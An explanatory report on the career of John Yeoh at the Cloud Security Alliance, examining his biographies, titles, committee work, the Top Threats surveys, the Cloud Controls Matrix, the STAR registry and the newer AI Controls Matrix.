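# John Yeoh: his career in cloud security research at the Cloud Security Alliance

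## What the official biographies say about John Yeoh

John Yeoh is the Chief Scientific Officer of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit that publishes guidance, control lists and certificates for cloud security and, more recently, AI security. He has worked on the CSA's research since 2011. Older pages give his previous title, Global Vice President of Research, sometimes shortened to Vice President of Research. Most public information about his career comes from official biographies published by employers and conferences, and the speaker or the employer usually supplies the text.

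Jim Reavis, a security entrepreneur and writer who is still the chief executive, launched the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in 2009, according to its *CSA Staff* page. In a paper on securing the US government's cloud systems, the Cloud Safe Task Force (2024) counted the CSA among its four founding "nonprofit corporations". Yeoh is one of the paper's six authors, so the description is not fully independent, but the publisher was MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. The CSA's website also carries a banner for "a public-interest 501(c)(3)", the American tax category for charities, but the phrase describes the CSAI Foundation, an AI body, and is not evidence of the CSA's own status. Dave Powner of MITRE told Federal News Network that the CSA "represents a lot of industry cloud service providers", so some of the companies it represents sell the services that its guidance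 covers.

The CSA produces its research through working groups, which are made up largely of volunteers from companies and public bodies. Each group takes on a subject and drafts publications about it with help from CSA staff. The CSA asks volunteers who apply to become research fellows whether they have chaired a group, led a white paper or reviewed drafts, and how many hours they put in. Fellows get a permanent profile on the website and a free attempt at the CSA's cloud security exam. The paid research staff is small by comparison. The staff page lists an associate vice president of research, a handful of research analysts and a project manager for research and development. Volunteers sometimes join the staff. Erik Johnson volunteered on the Cloud Controls Matrix, the CSA's list of security measures for cloud services, while he worked at the Federal Reserve, and became a senior research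 analyst at the CSA after he retired from the bank. With volunteers doing much of the drafting, the head of research probably spends more time starting groups and finding people for them than writing, and readers can learn little about him from a CSA publication unless the credits name him.

### Two texts in circulation

Yeoh's biographies amount to about two independent sources, fewer than there appear to be. Foundry's *John Yeoh*, a speaker page from the events arm of a technology publisher, repeats the text of the Cloud Security Alliance's profile, *John Yeoh*, word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm what the profile says.

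The second text is newer. Shared Assessments, a membership body for people who manage risks from suppliers, has used it on two pages titled *John Yeoh*. The older page, online by May 2024, lists him as Global Vice President of Research, while the newer one gives his present title and adds a few lines. Cybertech Israel, which runs a security conference, publishes a warmer rewrite of the same material. Phrases from the second text also appear in the author notes of the Cloud Safe Task Force's papers.

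| Where it appears | Title | Experience | CSA work since 2011 | Universities | Committees | US delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Chief Scientific Officer (old title in the text below) | over 15 years | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Foundry | the same | over 15 years | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shared Assessments, older | Global Vice President of Research | over 20 years | no | no | no | no |
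| Shared Assessments, newer | Chief Scientific Officer, EVP | over 20 years | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cybertech Israel | Chief Scientific Officer | over 20 years | no | no | yes | yes |

The versions differ mostly in which fashionable technologies they list. The CSA text calls Yeoh an expert in the Internet of Things, big data, security as a service and quantum technology. The older Shared Assessments version replaces big data and security as a service with DevOps and blockchain, and the newer one puts generative AI first. CBS has been added to the Wall Street Journal, Forbes and other outlets said to have featured his "works and collaborations", though no version identifies an article or a broadcast. The CSA text also includes "CSIS", probably the Washington think tank, in a list of professional organisations. The later texts have "CSA" instead, which may be a mistake.

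These biographies are good evidence of where Yeoh works and what his title is, since an employer knows who its officers are and has little reason to misstate it on its own website. But they are poor evidence of how much he did. CSA is praising its own executive when it calls him "a driving force behind the development of research within CSA since 2011", and Cybertech says his "strategic insights" have helped enterprises and governments adopt security technologies but names none of them.

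The CSA is more careful about the groups he helped to start, saying he was "part of the inception" of peer groups for the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection), the Software Defined Perimeter (a way of hiding a company's systems from anyone who hasn't proved who they are) and Security as a Service (security tools that customers rent over the internet). That wording doesn't make clear how large his role was. He might have proposed a group, recruited its first volunteers or run its meetings as a member of staff. The text doesn't include founding dates or the names of other founders.

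### Education and the years before 2011

The CSA says only that Yeoh's "academic studies include" the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Southern California, Eastern Washington University and the University of Washington, without giving degrees, subjects or dates. "Studies" could mean anything from a short executive course to a full degree, so the CSA's list doesn't establish that he graduated from any of them. The Shared Assessments and Cybertech biographies don't mention his education.

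None of the biographies names an employer before the CSA, and no other reliable source has been found that does. The Cloud Safe Task Force's February 2024 paper credited him with "more than 20 years of experience in research and technology". That would mean he started by early 2004, which leaves about seven years before 2011 unaccounted for. The CSA's figure of "over 15 years" is consistent with this, and seems not to have been updated. "Experience in research and technology" also may not mean continuous employment. He may have worked in corporate security or audit, since his stated specialisms include risk management and third-party assessment, but this is a guess.

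### Committees and government work

According to the CSA text, Yeoh "sits on numerous technology committees in government and industry". It lists the bodies by initials: the FCC (US Federal Communications Commission), NIST (US National Institute of Standards and Technology), ISO (International Organization for Standardization), IEEE (an engineers' association), CIS (presumably the Center for Internet Security) and the CSA itself. The newer Shared Assessments page and Cybertech have the same list. None of the biographies names a specific committee.

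A source outside the biographies confirms Yeoh's link to the FCC. The regulator takes advice from a Technological Advisory Council, whose working groups include engineers from industry. In slides for the Council's meeting of 7 December 2016, the FCC (2016) listed "John Yeoh – Cloud Security Alliance" among the 16 members of a 5G Security Subcommittee, alongside staff of AT&T, Verizon, Qualcomm and Ericsson. A second CSA representative, Brian Russell, was also a member.

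The FCC's *Roadmap for Future Unlicensed Services Working Group* (2015) and the presentations that follow it in the same file show how the CSA became involved. The Council's cybersecurity working group had been comparing published advice on securing consumer devices, and it found that the CSA's 53-page guidance on the Internet of Things stood out for its breadth because it covered processes as well as technologies. The group began to collaborate with the CSA's Internet of Things team, which had "recently joined". The group's 2015 member lists do not include Yeoh, but the sequence fits the CSA's account that he was present at the start of its work on connected devices, since the 2016 subcommittee continued the 2015 work.

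The subcommittee's task was to get security into the 5G standards before engineers had finished writing them, with connected devices as the main concern. The members published their recommendations as a white paper on 12 September 2016, then revised it with ATIS, an American telecoms standards body, whose committee approved a final version on 30 November. The next step was to turn the recommendations into formal change requests for 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network standards, in time for a meeting in February 2017. In the slides, the work is credited to the subcommittee as a whole, so it is unclear how much Yeoh contributed.

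The subcommittee in the FCC record belonged to a working group that reported to the Council, and the slides do not show that Yeoh was a member of the Council itself. The slides are also ten years old, while the biographies use the present tense. No member list with his name has turned up for NIST, ISO, IEEE or CIS. That is weak evidence against the claims about those bodies, because standards bodies often don't publish such lists, but it leaves the biographies as the only source for them.

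The most striking claim, and the hardest to check, is that Yeoh "represents the US as a delegate for cybersecurity relations to other nation-states". It appears on the newer Shared Assessments page, and Cybertech has a similar line. Neither gives the agency that appointed him, the countries or the dates. A delegate could be a member of an official negotiating team or a guest on a trade mission. Without a named appointing body, the claim shows only how Yeoh or the CSA describes the role.

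None of these biographies mentions Yeoh's work on the Cloud Safe Task Force, although it is well documented. MITRE, the CSA and two other non-profits, ATARC and the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, launched the task force in September 2023 in response to attacks on the US government's cloud systems. In his Federal News Network interview, Powner, who directs a policy centre at MITRE, named Yeoh among the people who "got together" to start it, though the transcript spells his name "John Yoe". ATARC's *Cloud Safe Task Force* event programme lists Yeoh among the speakers for the closing remarks of a session on measurement and monitoring.

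Yeoh is also a co-author of two of the task force's papers. The first, from February 2024, urged Congress to legislate on cloud security and asked for "greater reciprocity" between certification programmes, so that a provider with one certificate would not have to start again for the next. The CSA has an interest in this because it runs its own certification programme. The second, the Cloud Safe Task Force's *National Cloud Cyber Feed Initiative* (2024), proposed that the largest American cloud companies send live security data to a national dashboard for federal cyber agencies. Each paper has six authors and no note of who wrote what.

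### The change of title

The task force's papers also help to date Yeoh's move to his present post, Chief Scientific Officer. The papers of February and June 2024 still list him as Global Vice President of Research, as does a May 2024 copy of the Cloud Security Alliance staff directory. Saved copies of web pages suggest that he had the new title by May 2025, which would place the change between June 2024 and then. Firmer but later evidence of the title dates from 12 May 2026, when Foundry listed him as Chief Scientific Officer for a conference talk on how security chiefs should respond to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that can find unknown software flaws on its own.

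The CSA's profile of Yeoh is a sound source for his present title but not for his present duties, because only its heading has been updated. The heading calls him "Chief Scientific Officer", but the paragraph below still describes him as the Global Vice President of Research, who "will be evolving the scope" of the CSA's work. The future tense suggests that the paragraph was written when he took up the earlier job, or soon after. Foundry copied the profile with the same mismatch.

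Yeoh's duties as Chief Scientific Officer are unclear because no biography describes what the role involves at the CSA. The current staff page lists nobody as Global Vice President of Research; the nearest match is Hillary Baron, the associate vice president. It also lists a chief technology officer, a chief analyst and a chief innovation officer, so several people share the technical leadership. Yeoh may still run the research programme under a grander title, or he may have handed the daily work to Baron and moved to a more outward-facing role. Shared Assessments adds "EVP" (executive vice president) to his title, which indicates seniority but does not show which explanation is right.

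## From research analyst to head of research: press releases and report credits

The earliest dated record of Yeoh's work at the CSA is a press release from 4 October 2012, about a year after he joined. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Loss from Missing Mobile Devices Ranks as Top Mobile Device Threat* (2012) quotes him as a Research Analyst on the results of a survey. The CSA's Mobile Working Group had asked more than 200 people at businesses in 26 countries about the dangers of smartphones and tablets at work. Data loss from lost, stolen or discarded devices ranked first, followed by malware that steals information and then by leaks through badly written apps. Yeoh talked about employees' growing use of their own devices to reach company systems and data in the cloud, which he called "a tremendous concern for enterprises worldwide". He said the results would help the CSA write guidance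 on where companies should put their money and people.

The release is good evidence of his job title and shows that the CSA let him speak for its research early on. It is unclear who designed the survey. Aaron Tan's *Lost devices and malware top list of mobile security threats* (2012), on the Singapore site Techgoondu, has the same job title and quotation, but Tan took both from the CSA's statement.

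### Titles from 2012 to 2022

For the next few years Yeoh's name appears mostly in credits. The Cloud Security Alliance's web page for *New Security Guidance for Early Adopters of the IoT* (Internet of Things) lists him in its acknowledgements. The guidance came out on 20 April 2015, the date on the announcement *CSA Launches New Security Guidance for Early Adopters of the IoT* (2015). The Cloud Security Alliance also thanks him for a 2016 survey on identity, meaning the logins and permissions that control who can get into a system. Its main finding, as Knowles (2016) reported in *Compromised credentials a leading point of attack in data breaches*, was that stolen or leaked logins caused almost a quarter of breaches.

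These web credits don't show when he held each title, because the CSA updates the job title beside a person's name after a promotion. The page for the 2015 guidance lists him as Global Vice President of Research, a post he didn't hold until years later.

Yeoh was a senior research analyst in October 2016, according to eWeek's *Cloud Security Alliance Maps Out IoT Security Guidelines* (2016). The Cloud Security Alliance (2017) still gave him that title on 25 May 2017, when it announced a 35-page report on the security of internet-connected cars. But his blog post of the same day, *New CSA Report Offers Observations, Recommendations on Connected Vehicle Security* (2017), has the byline "Research Director/Americas". Most likely he had just been promoted and the press office was still using his old title. The byline is unlikely to be a later edit, because he has since held two more senior titles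 and an edit would probably have used one of them.

By August 2019 he was "Global Vice President/Research", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Releases New Research* (2019). No announcement of the promotion has been found, so it can only be dated to the roughly 26 months between the two releases.

The new title doesn't quite establish when Yeoh became its head, because Luciano Santos had been running research. Santos was once Executive Vice President of Research, according to the Cloud Security Alliance staff profile *Luciano (J.R.) Santos*. He was responsible for "all aspects" of the research portfolio and advised more than 30 working groups. The profile has no dates. An executive vice president normally outranks a vice president, so Yeoh may have worked under Santos for part of his time in the new post. On the 6 November 2020 episode of The Virtual CISO Podcast, a show for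 security chiefs, Yeoh introduced himself as "head of research". He said the job meant managing much of the CSA's research output, along with its relationships with standards bodies, federal agencies and professional organisations. He was still Global Vice President of Research in June 2022.

### How the CSA makes a Top Threats report

The Top Threats reports rank cloud security problems by surveying security professionals. They are the best record of what Yeoh did as vice president, because the 2019 edition, nicknamed the Egregious Eleven, includes both the CSA's method and its sign-offs. The details come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing* (2020), a lightly revised copy of that edition.

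The Top Threats Working Group began with 26 candidate problems, 12 updated from the previous report and 14 new. Members met several times to discuss how much each problem mattered to their own organisations, with the option to suggest others, and cut the list to 19. The group then asked security professionals to rate each of the 19 from 1 ("very insignificant") to 10 ("very significant"), and 241 people answered. It ranked the problems by average rating and dropped those below seven, which left 11.

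Members also sorted the remaining problems using STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme for classifying attacks by what they do, such as faking an identity or knocking a service offline. For each problem, they described the business damage, recent examples and the relevant security measures from the Cloud Controls Matrix.

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 703 people for the next ranking, the Pandemic Eleven of June 2022. The two lists compare as follows.

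| Place | 2019, Egregious Eleven | 2022, Pandemic Eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data breaches | Weak management of identities, logins, access and keys |
| 2 | Misconfiguration and poor change control | Insecure interfaces and APIs |
| 3 | Lack of cloud security architecture and strategy | Misconfiguration and poor change control |
| 4 | Weak management of identities, logins, access and keys | Lack of cloud security architecture and strategy |
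| 5 | Account hijacking | Insecure software development |
| 6 | Insider threat | Unsecure third-party resources |
| 7 | Insecure interfaces and APIs | System vulnerabilities |
| 8 | Weak control plane | Accidental disclosure of cloud data |
| 9 | Metastructure and applistructure failures | Misconfigured or exploited serverless and container workloads |
| 10 | Limited visibility of cloud use | Organised crime, hackers and persistent intruders |
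| 11 | Abuse of cloud services | Theft of data from cloud storage |

An API is an interface that lets one program use another. The control plane is the set of tools a customer uses to run its cloud systems. Metastructure connects the cloud's infrastructure to the layers above it, and applistructure covers the applications and the services used to build them. Serverless and container workloads are programs that run in the cloud without a dedicated server.

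In 2019, the CSA's main message was that concern had shifted away from problems that are the cloud provider's responsibility. Denial of service (flooding a system until it fails), flaws in shared technology, data loss by the provider and system vulnerabilities had been on the previous list but now scored too low to stay on it. Problems specific to the cloud replaced them, many of them for the customer to fix. The CSA concluded that senior managers' decisions now mattered more. In its press release, it suggested that providers might have dealt with the old problems, or that customers might have stopped seeing them as a serious business risk. The survey results fit both explanations. The group's choice of candidates may also explain part of the shift, since more than half of the 26 were new.

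According to the revision history, Yeoh approved the original publication on 6 August 2019, a corrected version that October and a third version in February 2020 that added thanks to a sponsor. Frank Guanco, another member of staff, approved a fourth version with small copy changes that April. So Yeoh had the authority to release the report under the CSA's name, and probably to hold it back. The chair was Jon-Michael Brook, a volunteer with a long career in security companies. Yeoh isn't one of the 13 listed contributors, and there is no sign that he chose the threats or wrote the entries.

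On its web page for *Top Threats to Cloud Computing* (2019), the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges Yeoh and Guanco alongside the contributors, though the report itself lists neither as a contributor. If signing off a report is enough to get a web credit, then Yeoh's earlier credits for the 2015 guidance and the 2016 identity survey show little more than that he was involved in some way.

### The same words in 2019 and 2022

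Yeoh commented on both editions, and his views seem to have changed little between them. In 2019 he said that the complexity of the cloud could be "the perfect place for attackers to hide", and called for better awareness, configuration and identity management. In 2022 he again said the cloud was a perfect hiding place, and found it "concerning" that companies still had trouble securing interfaces.

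Both comments repeat points from the conclusion of the 2019 report, which includes the hiding place, the "launchpad" for attacks, the worry about interfaces and the "call to action" in nearly the same words. In the 2022 press release, Brook made the call to action instead of Yeoh. Yeoh's 2022 comment also warns about insider threats, which were sixth on the 2019 list but are missing from the 2022 one. It looks as if someone updated an old text without checking it against the new results, and the rest of the release has the same problem. In it, the CSA said that respondents saw weak control planes and limited visibility as top concerns, but neither is among the eleven on the list. It also said that vulnerabilities in providers' systems had scored too low to include, but "system vulnerabilities" came seventh.

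The two comments are evidence of the CSA's message, which Yeoh was willing to put his name to, but they are poor evidence of what he had concluded from the 2022 survey. He may have written the original conclusion, but the credits suggest that other people did.

The lists support part of the message. Identity, configuration, interfaces and architecture are on both, and in 2022 they were the top four. Identity still ranks high in the newest edition. The Cloud Security Alliance's list of press coverage includes a Virtualization Review article of 24 August 2026 headlined "Identity, AI Lead CSA's 2026 Cloud Threat List".

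### What the rankings measure

A Top Threats ranking measures what security professionals worry about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often. Respondents in 2019 rated how "significant" each problem was, so a rare disaster and a common nuisance could get the same score. A similar gap had appeared in the 2012 mobile survey, where 81 percent of respondents believed that attacks through insecure Wi-Fi were already happening, yet Wi-Fi ranked only fifth.

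The entries also overlap. The 2019 list ranks data breaches first and misconfiguration second, but the CSA itself describes misconfiguration as a leading cause of breaches. One of its examples, a misconfigured Amazon storage area that exposed details of 123 million American households in 2017, belongs under both headings. The 2022 list has no general entry for data breaches, perhaps because the group had noticed the overlap.

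In the 2019 appendix, the group does not explain how it found its 241 respondents. For the 2026 edition, the Cloud Security Alliance put a banner on its website inviting visitors to "take the quick survey". Visitors who take the time to respond are not a random sample of the profession, and some presumably sell security products.

The exact order probably means little too. The 2019 appendix has no average scores, but all eleven averages must lie between seven and ten, so neighbours on the list differ by at most 0.3 of a point on average. Individual ratings on a ten-point scale could plausibly have a standard deviation of two points. Each average from 241 people would then have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, even if the sample were random. Some neighbours could easily swap places in a repeat survey.

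ExtraHop's sponsorship of both editions is a smaller concern. The company sells software that watches networks for intruders, so it would gain if customers worried about attackers hiding in the cloud. The CSA says that sponsors have no added influence on the content. Limited visibility, the entry closest to ExtraHop's business, was tenth in 2019 and absent in 2022, so any influence on the ranking did little to help the company.

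The best reply to the main objection is a companion report from September 2020, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing* (2020), subtitled *Egregious Eleven Deep Dive*. The working group traced nine cases from the attacker, through the threats and weaknesses involved, to the damage and the measures that could have prevented, detected or repaired it. Yeoh is among the 13 people acknowledged. The report wasn't written to answer critics, since the CSA had already produced the same kind of companion for its previous list, announced in *CSA Releases Top Threats to Cloud Computing* (2018).

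It answers them in part. The nine cases show that the listed threats do lead to real attacks, and how several can combine in one. For a company deciding what to fix, that may be more useful than the ranking. But nine cases can't show how often each threat occurs, and the group looked for them after it had made the list. It could probably have found nine good cases for the eight problems it had dropped. A proper test would start with a large set of breaches, chosen without reference to the list, and count the causes.

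Yeoh seems to accept this. The description of his undated webinar for security managers, *Top Threats to the Cloud for the Business*, advises them to compare "industry perception with actual threat data" in the Verizon DBIR, a yearly analysis of real incidents and breaches by the American telecoms company. They should then work through real attacks, vary the attackers' techniques using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and choose security measures from the Cloud Controls Matrix. On this advice the survey is one input among several, which is a more modest claim than the press releases make for it. (The speaker's note is less modest: it makes him a member of the FCC's advisory council, when the council's own slides put him on a subcommittee.)

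### Interviews and comments on AI

Interviews are a better guide to Yeoh's own views than prepared quotations. In 2016 he told eWeek that connected devices would repeat some of the lessons of cloud and mobile computing. He said manufacturers could address default passwords, while users could stop reusing passwords and limit what each device and app was allowed to do. Four years later, on The Virtual CISO Podcast, he cited default passwords as a reason for manufacturers to follow the CSA's list of security measures for connected devices.

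The podcast also gives some idea of how Yeoh worked with volunteers. His fellow guest, Aaron Guzman, was a product security leader at Cisco Meraki and co-chair of the CSA's Internet of Things group. When the host asked what was in the list, Guzman usually answered first and supplied the detail, down to a term he had changed in the second version because he found it unclear. Yeoh explained that connected devices needed their own list because many are tiny, some have no operating system, and they use different networks and encryption. He also did the recruiting, telling the host that anyone could comment on a draft during public review, but that by joining the group the host could see it sooner and help write it.

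Guzman also said that the group had started as part of the Mobile Working Group, whose survey Yeoh presented in 2012. That fits the CSA's claim that Yeoh was there when the work on connected devices began, though Guzman didn't say what Yeoh had done.

There is much less from Yeoh on AI. His clearest dated statement is in the Cloud Security Alliance's May 2017 release on connected cars, where he said that a safer system could come "only through the thoughtful use of disruptive technologies", among them machine learning and AI. He presented AI there purely as a defensive tool and didn't say how it would work. He was not one of the report's four lead authors, so he was again commenting on someone else's research.

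He later joined Bregg and colleagues for *ChatGPT Security Implications*, a panel with speakers from a hospital group, a consultancy and Microsoft. The listing has no date, but ChatGPT had "recently taken the world by storm", which suggests early 2023. The panel discussed what the chatbot meant for cloud security, and the description doesn't attribute a view to any of the four. Help Net Security, a trade news site, has also interviewed him about non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses to log in to other software. The headline, "Why fragmented strategies fail", suggests he wanted companies to manage all these identities in one place.

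## The Cloud Controls Matrix and STAR, and Yeoh's part in them

The Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) is the list from which Yeoh, in his webinar, told security managers to choose their measures. It dates from 2010, according to *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* (Skoutaris, 2025), and Yeoh joined the CSA the following year. Each entry is a control, a security measure that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. The Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) turns the controls into questions for cloud providers, and STAR is the public registry where providers post their answers or audit results.

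The current release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026), came out on 27 January 2026.

| Version | Domains | Controls | CAIQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 133 | 310 |
| 4.0 (2021) | 17 | 197 | 261 |
| 4.1 (2026) | 17 | 207 | 283 |

The domains are subject headings such as data centre security, encryption and human resources. In 2021 the CSA cut the number of questions while increasing the number of controls by almost half, so a longer questionnaire isn't necessarily more thorough. In the latest, smaller change, the CSA added 11 controls and removed one, according to *Cloud Security Alliance Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) v4.0.1*, a page from the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The new controls include keeping sensitive data out of activity logs and working out in advance how an attacker might get in. The CSA's overview page, *Cloud Controls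 Matrix*, still has the old count of 197.

### One control, from the list to the customer

Control AIS-02 is in the domain for application and interface security. Google Cloud's *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire Version 4.0.1* (2021) reproduces its text: "Establish, document and maintain baseline requirements for securing different applications." A baseline is a minimum standard, for example that every application must encrypt its traffic. The matching question, AIS-02.1, is whether the provider has established, documented and maintained such requirements. Version 4.1 has the same question without the word "different".

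Google answered "Yes" in September 2021 and marked the control as shared with the customer. It explained that its policies set a baseline for devices and applications within its own organisation, while customers had to set their own for the applications they ran on Google's cloud. A customer who read only the "Yes" might assume that Google's baseline also covered software they had built themselves.

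The CSA added the ownership labels to the questionnaire in 2021 to prevent this kind of mistake. Catteddu (2021), in *CAIQ v4 Released*, described the confusion over who is responsible for what as arguably one of the biggest sources of risk in the cloud, because some controls end up with nobody looking after them. A provider now has to choose one of five labels for each answer:

- The provider is fully responsible.
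- The customer is fully responsible.
- An outside company does the work, but the provider still answers to the customer for it.
- The provider and the customer share the responsibility.
- The provider and an outside company share the work, and the provider still answers for it.

The provider completes and submits the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Level 1* (2026) questionnaire, which the CSA publishes in the registry. A customer can then compare two competing providers' answers to AIS-02.1 before signing a contract. The provider can also point customers to the published answers instead of filling in a new form for each one.

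Google's cloud platform has been in the registry since February 2017. By August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* (2017) had three main entries: a self-assessment against version 4.1, dated 15 June 2026, and two September 2025 audit results against version 4.0.

### What a "yes" is worth

A "yes" to AIS-02.1 is fairly weak evidence, even from an honest provider, because the control lets the provider decide what goes into the baseline. Other controls are more specific. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *IAM-14* page quotes a login control that requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) at least for privileged users and access to sensitive data. An assessor could test that in an afternoon. The page also matches the control to attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which Yeoh's webinar paired with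 the CCM.

The bigger weakness is that providers assess themselves at STAR Level 1. Two questionnaires from the summer of 2026 show how uneven the results can be, though both come from the companies' own websites and may differ from any they submitted to the registry.

The first is from Let's Talk Solutions, a small British company that makes add-ons for Atlassian's workplace software. In *LT.Solutions Forge Applications* (2026), the company answered "Yes" to 185 of the 283 questions and "not applicable" to the other 98. Most of the "not applicable" answers concern work that Atlassian does, such as backups and disaster planning. Those controls do apply, and the CSA has a label for them under which the company would remain accountable to its customers. The company also redefined the labels so that "CSC", the CSA's abbreviation for the cloud customer, referred to Let's Talk Solutions. It explained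 this on the second page, but a reader who skipped to the answers would find 140 of them marked as the customer's responsibility.

On the cover of its questionnaire for a construction payments service, Oracle (2026) called it version 4.1, but the introduction refers to version 4.0 and the questions have the older wording. A customer who relied on the cover would think Oracle had answered the current questions. Oracle did answer AIS-02.1 in detail, stating that developers must deliver the service in a secured configuration and testers must try it in a copy of the live environment. But it provides all its answers "AS IS", without warranty, and states that they form no part of any contract. A customer who wants to hold Oracle to its baseline would have to get it into the contract separately.

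In *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider with the CSA STAR* (2024), the Cloud Security Alliance told customers they could trust that a provider who had put time and effort into a self-assessment submission was "serious about security". That is a generous reading, because effort is some evidence of good intentions, but a company can also put in a lot of effort to help its sales.

In June 2025 the CSA tacitly accepted that quality was a problem when it launched Valid-AI-ted, a tool that uses a large language model to check Level 1 submissions. Knowles (2025) described it as an automated quality check in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*. The provider gets a score, advice on improving its answers and, if it passes, a badge on its registry listing. Google's June 2026 self-assessment has the badge. The check is optional for cloud services.

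Such a tool should be good at catching answers that are vague, incomplete or inconsistent with the question, and it might well have flagged the relabelling by Let's Talk Solutions. But it checks only the questionnaire, so a provider with no baseline could still write a convincing paragraph about one. If providers learn which answers score well, their scores may also improve faster than their security.

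Level 2 deals with this more directly by bringing in an outside auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists three routes. A certification adds the CCM to an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An attestation adds it to a SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a company's controls. C-STAR, the third route, is for the Greater China market. All three also require a completed CAIQ, so the customer gets the provider's explanations along with the auditor's opinion.

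For AIS-02, an auditor could ask to see the baseline and then check whether a sample of applications met it. That is much better evidence than a "Yes" on a form, though it is still a judgement from one period and one version of the list. Google's two audits used version 4.0, so in August 2026 its listing had only Google's own answers on the controls that the CSA added in version 4.1. The listing also includes a "Trusted Cloud Provider" mark, which is separate from the audit results and doesn't require any test of the service. A company gets the mark by joining the CSA as a corporate member, volunteering regularly and having at least one employee who has passed the CSA's cloud security exam.

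The CSA benefits from wide use of the CCM and STAR. Anyone can download the CCM for free, but companies need a licence to build it into products they sell, and corporate members pay less for one. The CSA is therefore partly advertising when it describes the CCM as the standard for cloud security, though that doesn't make the CCM a bad list.

### Who led the programmes

The public record of the CCM and STAR mainly mentions people other than Yeoh. The table lists five of the main announcements and the CSA staff who wrote them or are quoted in them.

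| Announcement | Date | CSA staff |
|---|---|---|
| CCM version 4 | January 2021 | Jim Reavis, Daniele Catteddu |
| CAIQ version 4 | June 2021 | Daniele Catteddu |
| AI Controls Matrix | July 2025 | Daniele Catteddu |
| STAR for AI | October 2025 | Jim Reavis |
| CCM version 4.1 | December 2025 | Eleftherios Skoutaris |

Yeoh's name isn't in any of the five. Reavis, the chief executive, speaks for most of the CSA's large launches, so his appearances reveal little about who did the work. Those of Catteddu, the chief technology officer, are more informative, because he wrote detailed explanations of the questionnaire and the AI list and had been answering for the CCM since at least 2021. Skoutaris seems to have run the project day to day. When the CSA published a comparison of the CCM with a US government framework in May 2024, it called him a programme manager and research analyst and credited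 the drafting to the CCM Working Group. By December 2025 he was associate vice president for governance, risk and compliance products.

STAR began in August 2011. *CSA Rolls Out Security, Trust and Assurance Registry on Cloud Providers* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2011) described it as a free, searchable collection of self-assessments. Yeoh was then a research analyst in his first year at the CSA, so he is unlikely to have been in charge of it. Weber (2019) reported in *Former BSI official DiMaria gears up to promote Cloud Security Alliance's STAR* that John DiMaria had joined the CSA to publicise the registry after 15 years at the British Standards Institution.

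As with most CSA work, volunteers did much of the writing. According to the CSA, more than 70 people from providers, customers, auditors and consultancies developed version 4. In July 2024, the working group advertised in the CSA's *Call for Experts* (2024) for more experts to begin version 4.1.

Yeoh's general responsibility for research may still have included the CCM. Version 4 came out two months after he described himself on a podcast as head of research. In May 2024 he was Global Vice President of Research, and Skoutaris, who ran the CCM project, had "research analyst" in his title, so Skoutaris may have reported to him, directly or through someone else. Yeoh might also have approved CCM releases, as he did the 2019 Top Threats report. But Skoutaris worked for the CSA's European arm, and Catteddu was the CCM's technical spokesman, so Skoutaris could just as easily have reported through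 them.

Announcements name only a few people, and Yeoh may appear in a contributor list or in one of the many smaller updates. His absence from the five announcements is therefore weak evidence that he had no part in either programme, but a good reason not to credit him with leading one. His newer Shared Assessments biography lists "third-party assessment", the purpose of STAR, among his specialisms, but mentions neither STAR nor the CCM.

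Hillary Baron, the associate vice president of research, has spoken for the CSA about its 2026 surveys on AI agents, much as Yeoh used to about its surveys on mobile devices and cloud threats. This suggests she has taken over at least the public side of his old job, though it doesn't show that she wrote the surveys.

### From cloud controls to AI controls

In December 2023, the CSA made its main step into AI by launching the AI Safety Initiative with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. The initiative followed the CSA's usual method of bringing companies and volunteers together to write guidance. Yeoh's part in it is unclear.

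The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) followed on 10 July 2025. Catteddu (2025) presented it in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* as an extension of the CCM, with 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1 has 247 controls. The matrix keeps the cloud domains and adds one for the security of AI models. It also divides responsibility among more parties than the CCM does, because different companies may train the model, run the computers and build an application on top. Catteddu sorted the threats into nine categories, including data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and theft of the model.

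Much of the cloud list carried over to the AI list. For example, AIS-02 in Oracle's AI questionnaire of August 2026, a question about baseline requirements for applications, is almost identical to the cloud version (Oracle, 2026). New questions a few lines later cover filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and running AI tools in isolation from critical systems. These additions shifted the numbering. AIS-08 is about interfaces between programs in the cloud list but about hostile inputs in the AI list, so a company that copies its old answers by number will get some of them wrong.

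The new questions have the same weakness as the old ones. One is whether the provider has set security boundaries for AI agents, programs that can take actions by themselves. Oracle mostly describes firewalls, routers and separate networks, and adds that it keeps agents apart by similar means. These measures limit which systems an agent can reach, but Oracle doesn't specify what an agent may do with the access it legitimately has, which is probably what a customer would most like to know.

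The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 with the same two levels as the registry. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to the AI questionnaire. The first Level 2 route combined those answers with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted such certificates, and Zendesk was the first to add a self-assessment. The CSA has since added routes through ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

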